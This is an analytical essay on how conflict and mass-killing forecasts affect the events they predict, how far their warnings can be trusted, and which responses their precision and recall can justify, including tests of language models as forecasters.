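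A stable forecast can still be a bad one to act on. If the forecast is 20%, the region gets less help than it would with a forecast of 30%, and its risk is 20% instead of 15%. The 30% forecast would have been inaccurate, but it would have saved more lives. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them.

### When no forecast is correct

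An action threshold makes the effect of a forecast discontinuous, because the response starts all at once. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which every possible forecast is wrong. Officials act whenever the forecast exceeds 50%, and action always prevents the event. If the forecast is above 50%, the event doesn't happen, so the right forecast would have been 0%. If it is 50% or lower, nobody acts and the event happens, so the right forecast would have been 100%.

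Rewarding accuracy makes this problem worse. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In this example, a forecast of 51% leads to action and peace, and scores 0.26. A forecast of 50% leads to no action and an outbreak, and scores 0.25. Forecasters paid by the Brier score would earn the most by publishing 50% and letting the outbreak happen.

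*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) finds a similar incentive when the forecast only nudges the outcome. Suppose the true risk is 10% and publishing a forecast pulls it a tenth of the way towards the published figure. By Chan's formula, a forecaster paid according to squared error should report 5%. This lowers the risk to 9.5%, and low risks are easier to predict than moderate ones. Chan proposes paying forecasters a fixed salary and penalising them if an audit finds that they misreported, but sees no clear way to impose that penalty on an algorithm.

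Cases with no correct forecast are rarer when responses are less effective. Let r be the risk if nobody responds, e the effectiveness of the response and T the threshold. No forecast is correct when r is above T but the risk after a response, r × (1 − e), is not. With Mueller and Rauh's 4% threshold and 25% effectiveness, only countries with a risk between 4% and 5.3% have no correct forecast. In a country at 10%, the response lowers the risk to 7.5%, still above the threshold, so 7.5% is a correct forecast. If the response were 90% effective, no country between 4% and 40% would have a correct forecast.

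Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who can randomise can always find calibrated forecasts, however people react to them. In Boeken and colleagues' example, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 49% and 51%. Outbreaks would then follow half of the forecasts, so the forecasts would be right on average. But an outbreak would follow every forecast of 49% and none of 51%, so the forecasts would not help anyone. Perdomo warns that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

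The decision rule uses the risk if nobody responds, because that is the risk a response could reduce. An official therefore does not need a forecast that comes true. In the region where the risk is 30% if nobody responds, the forecast that comes true is 20%. An official with a 25% threshold who relied on that forecast would do nothing, although the 30% risk is above the threshold.

### How a forecast can prevent or cause violence

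A forecast of violence can prove wrong because people respond to it, and the intended response is prevention. Families may also flee a village before an attack, so they cannot be killed in it. A forecast can deter an attack too, since a commander who learns that foreign governments expect a massacre may expect them to watch and to punish it.

Fear can also make a forecast come true. If one side expects an attack, it may gain by striking first. The political scientist Idean Salehyan asks whether an 80% chance that North Korea will attack the South within a year would justify a pre-emptive strike. Such a strike would start the war it was meant to prevent, and there would be a 20% chance that North Korea would not have attacked that year. Salehyan adds that even a precaution could be dangerous. If South Korea, Japan and the United States put warships on alert, North Korea and China might take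 countermeasures, and an error on either side could then start a war.

Arming works the same way on a smaller scale, since a village that buys rifles for defence looks threatening to the next village. Repression can also provoke unrest. If police arrest the organisers of a march that would have been peaceful, the arrests may cause a riot.

Investors can make a forecast of violence come true without hostile intent. Mueller and colleagues cite research showing that the expectation of violence lowers asset prices and distorts the economy. Their own estimates link higher unemployment to more frequent and more intense violence. A forecast that drives out capital could therefore raise the risk of violence by destroying jobs.

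The same reaction can make a forecast more or less likely to come true. GESDA's *Predictive peacebuilding*, from a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, gives the example of a war prediction that makes people flee, which raises tensions and triggers the conflict. Flight protects the people who leave, but it may alarm those who stay or strain the district that receives them. This example, like Salehyan's, is hypothetical, so it shows what could happen but not how often.

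A forecast's effect on the risk of violence depends on who sees it. A confidential forecast changes the risk only through the people who receive it, so a ministry can quietly send mediators without frightening investors or militias. But secrecy also removes the deterrent effect of a public warning, and families who never hear the warning cannot act on it by leaving. When a public warning is a false alarm, the harm includes any violence that the warning itself causes.

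### Does expected intervention encourage rebellion?

People may also change their behaviour before any forecast appears, because they expect a response. Kuperman argues in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* that genocidal violence is often a state's retaliation against a group after some of its members have rebelled. If militants expect outsiders to protect the group, rebellion becomes less dangerous for them and more likely to succeed, so more of them rebel and more states retaliate. In *Mitigating the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, Kuperman compares this to moral hazard in insurance, where people who expect a payout take greater risks.

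Moral hazard can cancel the benefit of an effective intervention. Suppose intervention prevents one outbreak in four, and groups with no hope of rescue have a 12% risk of an outbreak. If the prospect of intervention raises that risk to 16%, intervention only brings it back down to 12%. A policy that prevents a quarter of outbreaks therefore reduces violence overall only if it raises the underlying risk by less than a third. Studying individual interventions would not reveal this, because they would still seem to prevent a quarter of outbreaks. The policy would do even worse if it encouraged rebellions in places the interveners never reached.

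Advocates of intervention reply that a credible threat should deter the perpetrators. *The Road to Hell* (Kydd and Straus 2013) compares the two arguments using a formal model of intervention. *Subsidizing Rebels, Taxing Atrocities* (Kydd 2017), a later paper on Syria, distinguishes two effects of a limited intervention, strengthening the rebels and penalizing the regime for attacking civilians. The dispute is partly about which effect is larger, and that depends on the type of response. Air strikes on an army penalize killing and also strengthen the rebels, while sanctions on commanders who order killings penalize it without giving the rebels much military help.

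Bílková, in *Some Caution, Please*, objects that the concept of moral hazard fits intervention badly and needs redefining, partly to take account of how likely genocidal violence is. The objection has force because a group that expects a massacre whatever it does has little to lose by rebelling, so the hope of rescue may hardly affect its choice. The insurance analogy also fails because militants take the risk while unarmed civilians suffer much of the loss. This could make the problem worse than in insurance, since it gives militants less reason to be careful.

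Kuperman's most important proposed reform, according to *Why R2P Backfires and How to Fix It*, is that outsiders who intervene for humanitarian reasons should avoid helping rebels unless the state has deliberately attacked civilians. This rule leaves little room for acting on forecasts, because they are most useful before the killing starts, when the rule forbids military help that favours the rebels. Outsiders can still mediate, monitor and aid civilians, which gives militants much less reason to start a war than military help does.

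### People who manipulate the data

Once a forecast brings in money or troops, people have a reason to influence it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a bank that predicts which customers will default. Customers who know this may change their payment habits to get a better score, so those habits no longer indicate default risk as they did before. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

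Rebels who want foreign intervention have a reason to exaggerate the violence against them. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya*, which draws on Kuperman's work, warns interveners about rebel propaganda that falsely claims genocide. Governments that want to avoid scrutiny have a reason to play violence down, and they may be able to influence forecasts through the news. Mueller and Rauh's model predicts risk from news articles, and more than four-fifths of the articles behind its 2021 version came from BBC Monitor, which translates broadcasts and press from over 150 countries. Articles about trade and the economy become rarer before outbreaks, so the model can assign lower risk when they are more common. A government could, in principle, lower its predicted risk by filling its state media with economic news.

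A group can manipulate a forecast without falsifying data. If everyone knows that peacekeepers deploy at 20% and the forecast stands at 18%, a militia that wants them there could stage a small attack to raise it. The rule would then have caused the violence. A secret threshold reduces this incentive but makes it harder to hold officials to the rule. Forecasters can also use sources that no single party controls, such as satellite images alongside news reports.

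### Why accuracy after deployment proves little

Suppose forecasters watch 100 districts, each with a 30% risk of an outbreak within a year. Officials respond wherever the forecast exceeds 20%, and the response halves the risk. In the first year the model correctly gives 30% for every district, officials respond everywhere, and 15 districts have outbreaks instead of 30.

Suppose 100 districts receive warnings and 85 of them have no outbreak. The response prevented an outbreak in 15 of those 85, and the other 70 warnings were false. An evaluator who ignores the response counts all 85 as false alarms. Nobody can tell which 15 outbreaks the response prevented, as Salehyan also notes.

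The engineers then retrain the model on the first year's data. Its forecast falls to 15%, which is below the threshold, so officials do not respond and 30 districts have outbreaks. The next retraining brings the forecast back to 30%, and the cycle starts again. Over ten years there are 225 outbreaks, compared with 150 if officials had responded every year. Training on more years of data weakens the cycle but does not end it. If the engineers average all the years since the system started, the forecast hovers around the 20% threshold, officials respond in about two years out of three, and there are about 200 outbreaks.

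An error can be harder to notice when acting on it makes the forecast come true. Suppose a district has a 10% risk of an outbreak, but the model gives 25%. Officials send troops, and their presence angers people enough to raise the risk to 25%. Across 100 such districts, about 25 would have outbreaks, as forecast, compared with about ten without the troops. The forecasts look calibrated, and retraining on these outcomes leaves the estimate at 25%, so officials keep sending troops.

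*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in medicine. In its hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the end-stage cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prognosis, so they no longer get radiotherapy, although it works better on those tumours. They die sooner as a result, and the model separates long survivors from short ones even better than before. An aid agency could do similar damage by pulling out of districts with a high predicted risk if its work had been helping to keep the peace.

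The usual measure of this kind of separation is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with an outbreak had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose 50 districts have a 30% risk and 50 have a 10% risk, and officials respond only in the riskier group. The AUC is 0.66 before they respond. It falls to 0.56 if the response halves the risk in the riskier group, and rises to 0.72 if the response is harmful and raises the risk there to 45%.

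In this case a fall in the AUC is a good sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that it is a bad sign if every place received the response before the model was introduced and officials now withhold it from low-risk places. The fall then means that the places they dropped needed the help. These results assume two groups and an earlier policy of treating everybody or nobody, so they do not directly apply to a ministry whose responses varied from place to place. Even so, an evaluator who doesn't know the earlier policy cannot interpret the AUC.

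They also find that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because using it changed nothing. In the example of the 100 districts, the model was calibrated before the response and overestimated the risk afterwards, which is a sign that the response worked. The model that led to troops being sent into calm districts was wrong before and calibrated afterwards.

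The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, a standard test of economic forecasts, checks whether outcomes rise one for one with forecasts. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) presents a model in which policymakers react to forecasts and the forecaster is unsure how strongly. Good forecasts are then biased, their errors are predictable, and the slope of the regression can even be negative. Conflict forecasts could show the same pattern. If a response cuts the risk from 30% to 6% in some districts while others stay at 10% without one, outbreaks will be less common in the districts with the higher forecasts.

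Errors like these can also be useful. The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is that a model built on past behaviour may fail when a new policy changes that behaviour. Mueller and colleagues use the phrase "inverse Lucas critique" for the reverse inference. If a policy works, it makes the forecasts systematically wrong, so the errors are evidence about the policy. One study has used this idea to estimate the effect of power-sharing agreements. The method needs a forecast that does not take the policy into account, and it cannot separate the policy's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time.

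### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Police forecasts have a further problem, because the police response also affects which data are collected. Police record drug offences mainly where they patrol. If a model directs them to places where they made arrests before, they make more arrests there, and the new data appear to justify the patrols. *Predictive Enforcement* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2024) cites a simulation in which Lum and Isaac fed drug arrests from Oakland, California, into PredPol, a commercial policing algorithm. The algorithm concentrated patrols in two areas, although health survey data suggested that drug use was spread over many more.

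Che and colleagues show that the loop does damage even if the police draw no false conclusions from the data. In their model, a neighbourhood switches at random between a safe state and a high-crime state, and police learn which state it is in only by patrolling. Suppose it spends 30% of the time in the high-crime state, and patrols are worthwhile only when the chance of that state is above 40%. After an arrest, the police know the state is high-crime, so they keep patrolling. If they find nothing for a while, their estimate of that chance falls to 40% and they leave. Without patrols they get no new data, so their estimate drifts towards 30% and they never return. In the long run, they do no better than a force that ignored the data from the start.

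The best policy in the model is to patrol even when the probability of crime is somewhat too low for the immediate benefit to justify it, because a patrol also brings information. This policy also deters more crime, because offenders expect more patrols. Reports from the public help too, since police then learn about places they do not visit. The advantage disappears if potential offenders have the same data and can predict as well as the police, which is a reason to be careful about publishing detailed forecasts.

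The loop is weaker for killings and large riots, which people notice whether or not police are there. But police find hidden weapons, small scuffles and illegal gatherings mostly where they look. A model that uses records of these as warning signs could lead police to return to the same district year after year. Journalists could create a similar loop if they travel to places that forecasters call dangerous and the model then uses their reports.

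### What can be done about it

The most direct remedy is to forecast the risk under each possible action. A forecaster would publish "30% if nobody responds, 15% if mediators go" instead of "15%". An official can apply the threshold to the 30% and calculate from the two numbers that mediation is 50% effective. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct forecast of this kind exists whenever the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. In their example with a threshold of one half, the correct forecast is "100% without action, 0% with it".

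A forecast conditional on mediation is still wrong if publishing it frightens militias into arming. Making the forecast conditional also doesn't stop people from manipulating it. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that their bank could allow for the effect of its own interest rates by making the forecast conditional on them, but that customers who alter their finances to suit the model are harder to deal with.

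Conditional forecasts are also hard to produce from past data. Mediators usually go where trouble is expected, so mediation and violence often occur together, and a naive model may wrongly predict that mediation causes violence. If officials respond to every high forecast, there are no recent data on what happens when they don't, so the forecast for no response is a guess that nobody can check.

Rewarding accuracy does not solve this either. Suppose mediation leaves a 30% risk of violence, while a crackdown makes violence 95% certain. The crackdown's outcome is easier to predict, with an expected Brier score of 0.05 compared with 0.21 for mediation. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy could therefore claim that mediation is 99% certain to end in violence. Officials would choose the crackdown, and nobody would test the claim about mediation. Boeken and colleagues propose rewarding the forecaster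 according to how well the decision-maker fares, with an additional reward for accuracy.

Held-out cases supply the missing evidence. In the example of the 100 districts, officials could choose ten at random each year and not respond there. They would expect 165 outbreaks over ten years, 15 more than if they always responded but 60 fewer than with the model that swings between 30% and 15%. Ten cases give too little evidence in a single year, because chance alone would produce two or fewer outbreaks more than a third of the time. The engineers would have to pool several years, which works only if the underlying risk stays roughly constant.

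Leaving people unprotected to collect data is hard to defend if the response clearly works and there is enough of it. It is easier to defend near the threshold for acting, where responding and not responding have about the same expected value, so choosing at random loses little. It is also easier if a ministry has, say, ten teams for 25 similar districts, because 15 will go without one anyway and a lottery is a fair way to decide which.

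Randomisation helps little with the rarest events. Distinguishing a 30% risk from a 15% risk by the usual statistical standards takes about 120 cases with a response and 120 without. Distinguishing 4% from 3%, the difference that Mueller and Rauh's effective intervention would make at their threshold, takes about 5,300 of each. Reaching that number at 25 interventions a month would take almost 18 years. There will never be enough cases of mass killing, so officials will have to rely on evidence from smaller outbreaks.

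A log of responses costs far less and endangers nobody. For each forecast, officials would record what it was at the time, whether they responded, and if so, how and when. Forecasters could then separate the outcomes that followed a response from those that did not. This requires governments to share what they did, but users of VIEWS rarely tell its developers. To avoid revealing a mediation still in progress, governments could share the records after a delay or give them to a trusted evaluator.

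## How often the warnings are right

Forecasters test their models in two ways. In a back-test, they train a model on data up to a past date, use it to forecast the following months, and compare the forecasts with what happened. In a live test, they publish forecasts of future months and score them once those months have passed. Most of the evidence comes from back-tests, because a live record of rare events takes many years to build.

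An official who acts on forecasts above a set threshold needs to know the precision and recall of the warnings at that threshold, and the base rate of the events being forecast. Forecasters often emphasize overall accuracy or AUC instead, but both can be high when most warnings are false.

### Why a high score can hide false alarms

Chris Perry of the International Peace Institute described an early example in The Global Observatory. His team used machine learning to predict violence in individual districts from past violence there. Overall accuracy was very high, and almost all the errors were false alarms. Because violence was so rare, these errors hardly affected the accuracy figure, so Perry recommended judging progress by the false alarms. They tended to cluster near real violence, so even a wrong warning could direct an aid agency to roughly the right area.

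The AUC does not depend on the base rate, because it is the probability that a model scores a random outbreak higher than a random peaceful case. If peaceful cases become ten times as common, the AUC stays the same, but there are ten times as many false alarms at the same cutoff. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.92, and its scores for outbreaks and for peaceful cases follow bell curves of equal width. At a cutoff that catches half the outbreaks, it raises a false alarm in 2.3% of peaceful cases. If the base rate is 3.8%, 46% of its warnings are right, but if the base rate is 0.2%, only 4% are.

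Both base rates come from Mueller and Rauh's data. The first is the average over all peaceful months, and the second is the rate in countries at peace for more than ten years.

### Outbreaks of conflict

Mueller and Rauh tested their month-ahead forecasts on every month from February 2005 to August 2020, retraining the model as they went. Their model, which used four million news articles, had an AUC of 0.92 over all cases. A model without the articles had the same AUC using only the number of months since the last battle death, since the last month with at least 50 deaths, and since the last month with at least 500.

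The three numbers predict so well because the monthly risk falls steeply once fighting stops, from close to 40% to 0.5% after two years and 0.2% after ten. A model given the date of the last battle death can rank a country that stopped fighting last month above one quiet for decades, which is enough to produce a high AUC. Officials learn little from this ranking because they already know which countries have just stopped fighting.

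Mueller and Rauh therefore scored the same forecasts separately for countries without a conflict death in ten years. For these countries, the three numbers had an AUC of 0.53, about as good as guessing. The news text had an AUC of 0.79 (margin of error 0.72 to 0.86), so it does contain early signs of trouble. But under the bell-curve assumption, with a base rate of 0.2% and a cutoff that catches half the outbreaks, about one in 130 warnings from a model with that AUC would be right.

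At the 4.7% cutoff, 16% of the model's warnings were right, and it caught about four outbreaks a month. The data since 1989 contain five to six outbreaks a month. If outbreaks were about as common in the test period, the model caught roughly 70% of them.

In Lesotho, the forecast rose above the cutoff during the political crisis of 2014, when gunfire accompanied an alleged coup attempt, but the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which supplies the death counts, recorded no outbreak. In Belarus, the forecast was low when UCDP recorded violence in August 2020. Tunisia and Cameroon stayed above the cutoff for a long time before violence broke out. Nearly all of those warnings count as false alarms in a month-ahead test, although mediators could have used the time.

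With a longer forecast window, more early warnings count as correct. Mueller and colleagues back-tested ConflictForecast's predictions of whether armed conflict would break out within 12 months, covering January 2010 to August 2022. Across all outbreaks, precision was above 80% at a recall of just over 50%. For outbreaks after at least five years of peace, where the base rate is a few percent, precision was about 20% at a recall of 20%, meaning that about 80% of warnings were false and 80% of outbreaks came without a warning.

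Mueller and colleagues also tested a version that uses only news. It does worse on average because it lacks data on past violence. But in countries that have had five years of peace, it can beat the full model if officials want only a handful of warnings. Mueller and colleagues suggest consulting both, because the full model gives so much weight to past violence that it reacts slowly to bad news from a calm country.

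Mueller and colleagues' model of violence intensity forecasts deaths per head over the next three months in countries that are already fighting. They sorted the results into escalation, de-escalation and no change. The model caught 71% of escalations, which made up 5.6% of cases, but it was also wrong in 13% of the cases where nothing changed. Those cases were so common that the model made about 2,800 errors on them, compared with about 950 escalations caught. If most of the errors were false alarms of escalation, only about one escalation warning in four was right. The model caught only 7% of de-escalations.

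Even with more data, new violence in peaceful places seems hard to forecast. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Bazzi, Blair and colleagues (2019) studied Colombia and Indonesia because these countries have the richest local data. They combined two decades of detailed violence records with hundreds of yearly risk factors to forecast one year ahead. Their models reliably identified places where violence is persistently high, but predicted new outbreaks and escalations poorly. They concluded that even with the best available data, the forecasts were not good enough for a workable early-warning system.

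Robert Blair, Christopher Blattman and Alexandra Hartman used surveys instead, in *Predicting Local Violence* (2017). They asked residents of Liberian communities about local conditions in 2008 and about violence in 2010, and trained their models on the answers. They made their forecasts for 2012 before collecting that year's data, so the forecasts could not use later information. The AUC was between 0.65 and 0.74, depending on the type of violence. These scores are modest, but surveys can reach villages that newspapers don't cover.

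Researchers disagree about how far ahead a forecast can usefully look. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) tests forecasts over six months, arguing that three may be too short for a warning system and that twelve probably exceed the limits of reliable prediction. Mueller and Rauh's AUC is higher for year-ahead forecasts, at 0.96, than for month-ahead ones. This is weak evidence against that argument, because the year-ahead model only has to predict whether an outbreak will occur during the year, not when. In countries with ten years of peace, its AUC was lower, at 0.73.

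### Predicting how many people will die

VIEWS forecasts numbers of deaths, so its developers mostly score the size of its errors. In their 2023/24 challenge, 13 teams forecast deaths in state-based conflict for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. They also made back-test forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to the previous October. The main score, the continuous ranked probability score, compares the whole range of outcomes in a forecast with the actual figure, and lower scores are better. For a forecast that gives a single number, the score is the size of the error in deaths.

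Hegre and colleagues set simple benchmarks for the teams to beat. Forecasting no deaths anywhere scored 56.8 for 2018–2023, which is the average number of deaths per country per month. Treating each country's last 12 monthly figures as equally likely outcomes scored 49.4, only 13% better. Repeating the last known month's figure scored 158, largely because it did very badly for 2023. The likely reason is Ethiopia, where the war peaked in October 2022, the last month of data for that forecast, and stopped with a ceasefire in November.

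Peace is even more common at the local level, where about 99% of the monthly figures for the 55-kilometre squares are zero. A forecast of no deaths anywhere scored 0.45, the same after rounding as the best of the other benchmarks, which uses recent deaths in a square and its neighbours. A forecast of universal peace is useless to an aid agency, so a score on which it nearly matches the best benchmark is a poor measure of usefulness. In an earlier VIEWS competition, most entries did worse than a model that predicted no change in deaths.

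*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in the new challenge that first estimates whether a square will have any deaths and then how many. Its models outperformed nearly all benchmarks up to a year ahead, although by small margins. Using simulated data, the paper shows that small margins probably reflect sizeable differences in quality when almost all the outcomes are zero. The models' advantage comes from places with violence, and the benchmarks did better in countries without any. PRIO's interim ranking during the live test placed the models among the leading local forecasts.

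The choice of score can also change the ranking. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) compares a new model, HydraNet, with a 2020 version of VIEWS and with a no-change benchmark. Both models clearly beat the benchmark on most measures, but the benchmark stayed competitive on the Brier score because its forecasts are so cautious. HydraNet uses only the pattern of past violence, while VIEWS also uses political and economic data. HydraNet still beat VIEWS on average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. This again suggests that most of the predictive power comes from past violence.

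VIEWS has a short live record. PRIO's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025) reports that it correctly named six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. Precision and recall were both 60% in 2023 and 70% in 2024, because forecast and outcome each contain ten names. A random list would have got about one name right over the two years. However, wars often last for years, so copying the previous year's list would also have scored well, and PRIO does not make that comparison. Most newspaper readers could have named in advance the four deadliest places in the year to July 2025, which were Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Sudan, according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*.

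The totals are less reliable than the ranks. The projection of 28,300 deaths in Ukraine for 2026 is less than half the 59,600 that UCDP had recorded for 2025 by the time of the forecast. Part of the gap comes from the real possibility that the war would end, which lowers the average, but PRIO also acknowledges that VIEWS forecasts tend to be conservative. An official who uses these totals as the damage from war in the threshold formula may therefore set the threshold too high.

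### Mass killing

The Early Warning Project tests its model by fitting it to earlier years and forecasting later ones. About two in three of the countries that went on to have a new mass killing were among the 30 ranked highest in that year's list. A random selection of 30 of the 168 countries would have included fewer than one in five.

At the base rate of 1.4% a year, two to three of the 168 countries see a new mass killing. If the list of 30 countries includes two-thirds of those, about 5% of the listed countries see a new mass killing within a year, and about 10% within the two years that each forecast covers. The other 138 countries have a yearly risk of about 0.6%, so a listed country is about nine times as likely to see a new mass killing as an unlisted one. The list classifies about 83% of countries correctly over a year, compared with almost 99% for a forecast of no new mass killings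 anywhere.

The probabilities may be too low. If mass killings begin in 1.4% of countries a year, two-year forecasts should average about 2.8%, but the project's forecasts average 1.6%. This may be because mass killings have become rarer than the record since 1960 suggests, and the model reflects that. If they haven't, the true risk is on average nearly twice the published one, and India's 7.5% could be closer to 13%. Only many years of scored forecasts can show whether the probabilities are too low. In the 2024–25 edition, just four countries, Chad, Sudan, Myanmar and Pakistan, had a forecast two-year risk above 10%.

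### Protests and roadblocks

Unrest is common, so high precision is easier to reach in forecasting it and means less. Bolivia's main routes have roadblocks on about four days in ten, so a rule that predicted one every day would have about 40% precision and 100% recall but no skill. A useful forecast has to identify the days when the risk is well above or below 40%.

EMBERS, which warned a US intelligence agency of protests in Latin America from 2012, had a strict test for its time. An outside team scored its warnings against newspaper reports after the event, so no later information could leak into the forecasts. It reported an average lead time of nine days, longer than that of the later systems, which look up to a week ahead for roadblocks in Bolivia and one day ahead for protests in Bangladesh.

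The main difficulty in setting an action threshold is that many protests never become riots. If one protest in fifty turns violent, a forecast of a 90% chance of a protest tomorrow implies a 1.8% chance of violence. A police commander who mistakes the 90% for the risk of violence will deploy far too many officers, and their presence may provoke the crowd.

### Language models as forecasters

Researchers have tested language models mainly on escalation in countries already at war. The two 2026 forecasting studies used Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, both released in 2024. Current models are far more capable, so the results show how a language model can fail at this task but don't measure how well the best ones now do.

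In the escalation test of *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, deaths passed the 130% mark in 65 of the 310 cases, or 21%. When asked once, Llama caught 25 of the 65, and about 22% of its warnings were right. In the best method tested, the model first identified why it was uncertain, for instance because sources conflicted, and then received an instruction suited to that problem. With this method it caught 44 of the 65, and about 26% of its warnings were right.

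The study's main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high. The best method scored 0.379, not much better than the 0.347 from always predicting escalation. The single forecast scored 0.278, which is worse than always predicting escalation. After the researchers recalibrated the models' confidence, every method's probabilities had a Brier score of about 0.166, the same score a forecaster would get by giving every case a 21% chance.

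Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked a related question about 22 countries. The models received only the country's name and the dates, so the test measures what they had learned in training. Nemkova grouped the countries by the number of English-language news articles per recorded conflict event, which was 0.29 for Myanmar and 63.9 for Israel. The test has 660 cases, with escalation in 20% of them. Each table cell gives precision, then recall.

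| | Little coverage (53 escalations in 210 cases) | Medium coverage (74 in 330) | Heavy coverage (5 in 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict escalation | 25%, 100% | 22%, 100% | 4%, 100% |
| Logistic regression | 29%, 64% | 33%, 53% | 23%, 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25%, 100% | 26%, 74% | 6%, 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22%, 60% | 28%, 49% | no warnings, 0% |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the least-covered countries, so its answers there could not distinguish months with escalation from months without it. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from the most-covered countries, so it missed all five real escalations there, including Israel's in October 2023. In effect, both models' predictions in these groups depended on the kind of country, not the month.

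The logistic regression used no country names, only 11 measures of recent violence, such as total deaths and whether they were rising. Its overall precision was 30% at a recall of 59%, which is better than either language model but only one and a half times the base rate. Nemkova then gave the language models counts of conflict events for the previous three months, and their performance mostly got worse. GPT-4o's recall in the least-covered countries fell from 60% to 15%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the regression also had death counts and more recent data. Still, it suggests that people should check that a language model beats a simple formula in the countries where they plan to use it for warnings.

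Language models can also distort forecasts when organisations use them to turn news reports into data. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, had models classify reported events in Nigeria and Cameroon. Gemma, a small general-purpose model, labelled as many as 18% of battles between armed groups as attacks on civilians and never made the opposite mistake. Loaded wording changed up to two-thirds of the general models' labels for Cameroon. Two models that Muki and Owolabi trained on African conflict data were at least 94% accurate, but in Nigeria they treated state violence as legitimate more often than similar violence by other groups. A forecasting system trained on such labels could underestimate the danger from a government's own forces.

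### What back-tests cannot show

A back-test is meant to use only what a forecaster knew at the time. Data leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date gets into the model and makes it look better than it was. Mueller and Rauh guard against it by re-estimating their news topics for each month of the test. They also warn that statistical agencies revise economic figures years later, so a test that uses the revised figures includes information that was not available at the forecast date. Mueller and colleagues introduced a subtler leak by choosing their model's settings based on its performance in 2010–2015, which is part of their test period. The effect is probably small, because the AUC did not fall after 2015.

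Leakage is a bigger danger with language models, because their training data may include reports of the outcome. Nemkova's test cases begin around September 2023, close to the end of both models' training data, so few of them can have leaked. She also argues that a model that had memorized outcomes would not have given the same answer for every month. Newer models are trained on more recent news, so researchers will have to test them on newer wars or, better, on live forecasts.

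Delays in coding the data also make back-tests look more accurate than live forecasts. UCDP releases preliminary death counts about a month late and corrects them afterwards, but a researcher who runs a test years later often uses the corrected figures. The VIEWS challenge reduces the problem by leaving a two-month gap between the last data and the first forecast month. ConflictForecast publishes its news-only forecasts in the first week of the month and the full version after the 20th, when the death counts arrive. In a fast-moving crisis, the news-only forecast is therefore available at least two weeks earlier, but it is less accurate. The Early Warning Project has a much longer delay. Its December 2024 list used data from 2023, so it did not reflect the killing of protesters in Bangladesh or the fall of Syria's government in 2024.

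UCDP relies mostly on news reports, so it misses some violence, and Mittermaier and colleagues point out that nobody can say how much. When killings go unreported because journalists cannot reach a place, the test counts a forecast of peace there as correct. Measured recall is therefore too high in the places that get the least news coverage.

Responses to unrest distort back-tests too, because a forecast of an outbreak that mediators prevented counts as a false alarm. This understates precision, probably most where governments were already paying attention.

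Finally, because these events are rare, there are few to test forecasts on. If the Early Warning Project's test contained 20 new mass killings, a measured recall of two-thirds would be consistent with a true recall of about 45% to 85%.

### Which responses the forecasts can justify

Mueller and Rauh's figures give thresholds of 4% for an effective response and 20% for an ineffective one. The hypothetical comparison with mediation put the threshold for troops at 60%. The table shows the best test result for each event. Some figures are estimates calculated from the published ones.

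| Event | Horizon | Base rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any conflict death, all peaceful countries | 1 month | 3–4% | 16% | about 70% |
| Armed conflict, all countries | 12 months | well under 20% | over 80% | about 50% |
| Armed conflict after five years of peace | 12 months | a few percent | about 20% | about 20% |
| New mass killing, 30 listed countries | 1 year | 1.4% | about 5% | about 67% |
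| Sharp rise in deaths, countries at war | 30 days | 20% | 30% | 59% |

Precision is an average, so an official with a 20% threshold who acted on every warning in the third row would act on some countries with a risk well below 20%. A list of only the countries whose own risk passes 20% would be shorter and have lower recall.

A 4% threshold can be met almost everywhere. Where fighting has just stopped, the base rate alone exceeds it, so mediators can stay in place without waiting for a forecast. In countries at peace for ten years, the monthly base rate is 0.2%, so a forecast has to identify months with about twenty times the usual risk. The news-based model did identify some, for example in Tunisia and Lesotho. Over a 12-month horizon, a warning list with 20% precision easily justifies sending mediators if their work still has an effect months later. But the list misses most outbreaks in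 peaceful countries, so governments also need people on the ground who can raise the alarm.

With a threshold of 20%, the forecasts justify a response mainly in countries with recent violence. A few long-peaceful countries will also pass the threshold each year, and officials should expect about four in five warnings to come to nothing. In countries already at war, violence escalates within a month about 20% of the time, so an aid agency whose threshold for moving in food is 20% or lower can keep supplies in place. It needs a forecast only to decide which country to supply first.

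Only the year-ahead forecasts for all countries reach 60% precision, mainly because they include countries that have just been at war. Even for these forecasts, a precision of 80% does not by itself justify sending troops. In a small country, ConflictForecast counts even a few deaths a month as armed conflict. Violence on that scale does far less damage than the 60% threshold is based on, so the threshold for sending troops is higher. A defence ministry also can't learn from the forecast in which month it would need the soldiers.

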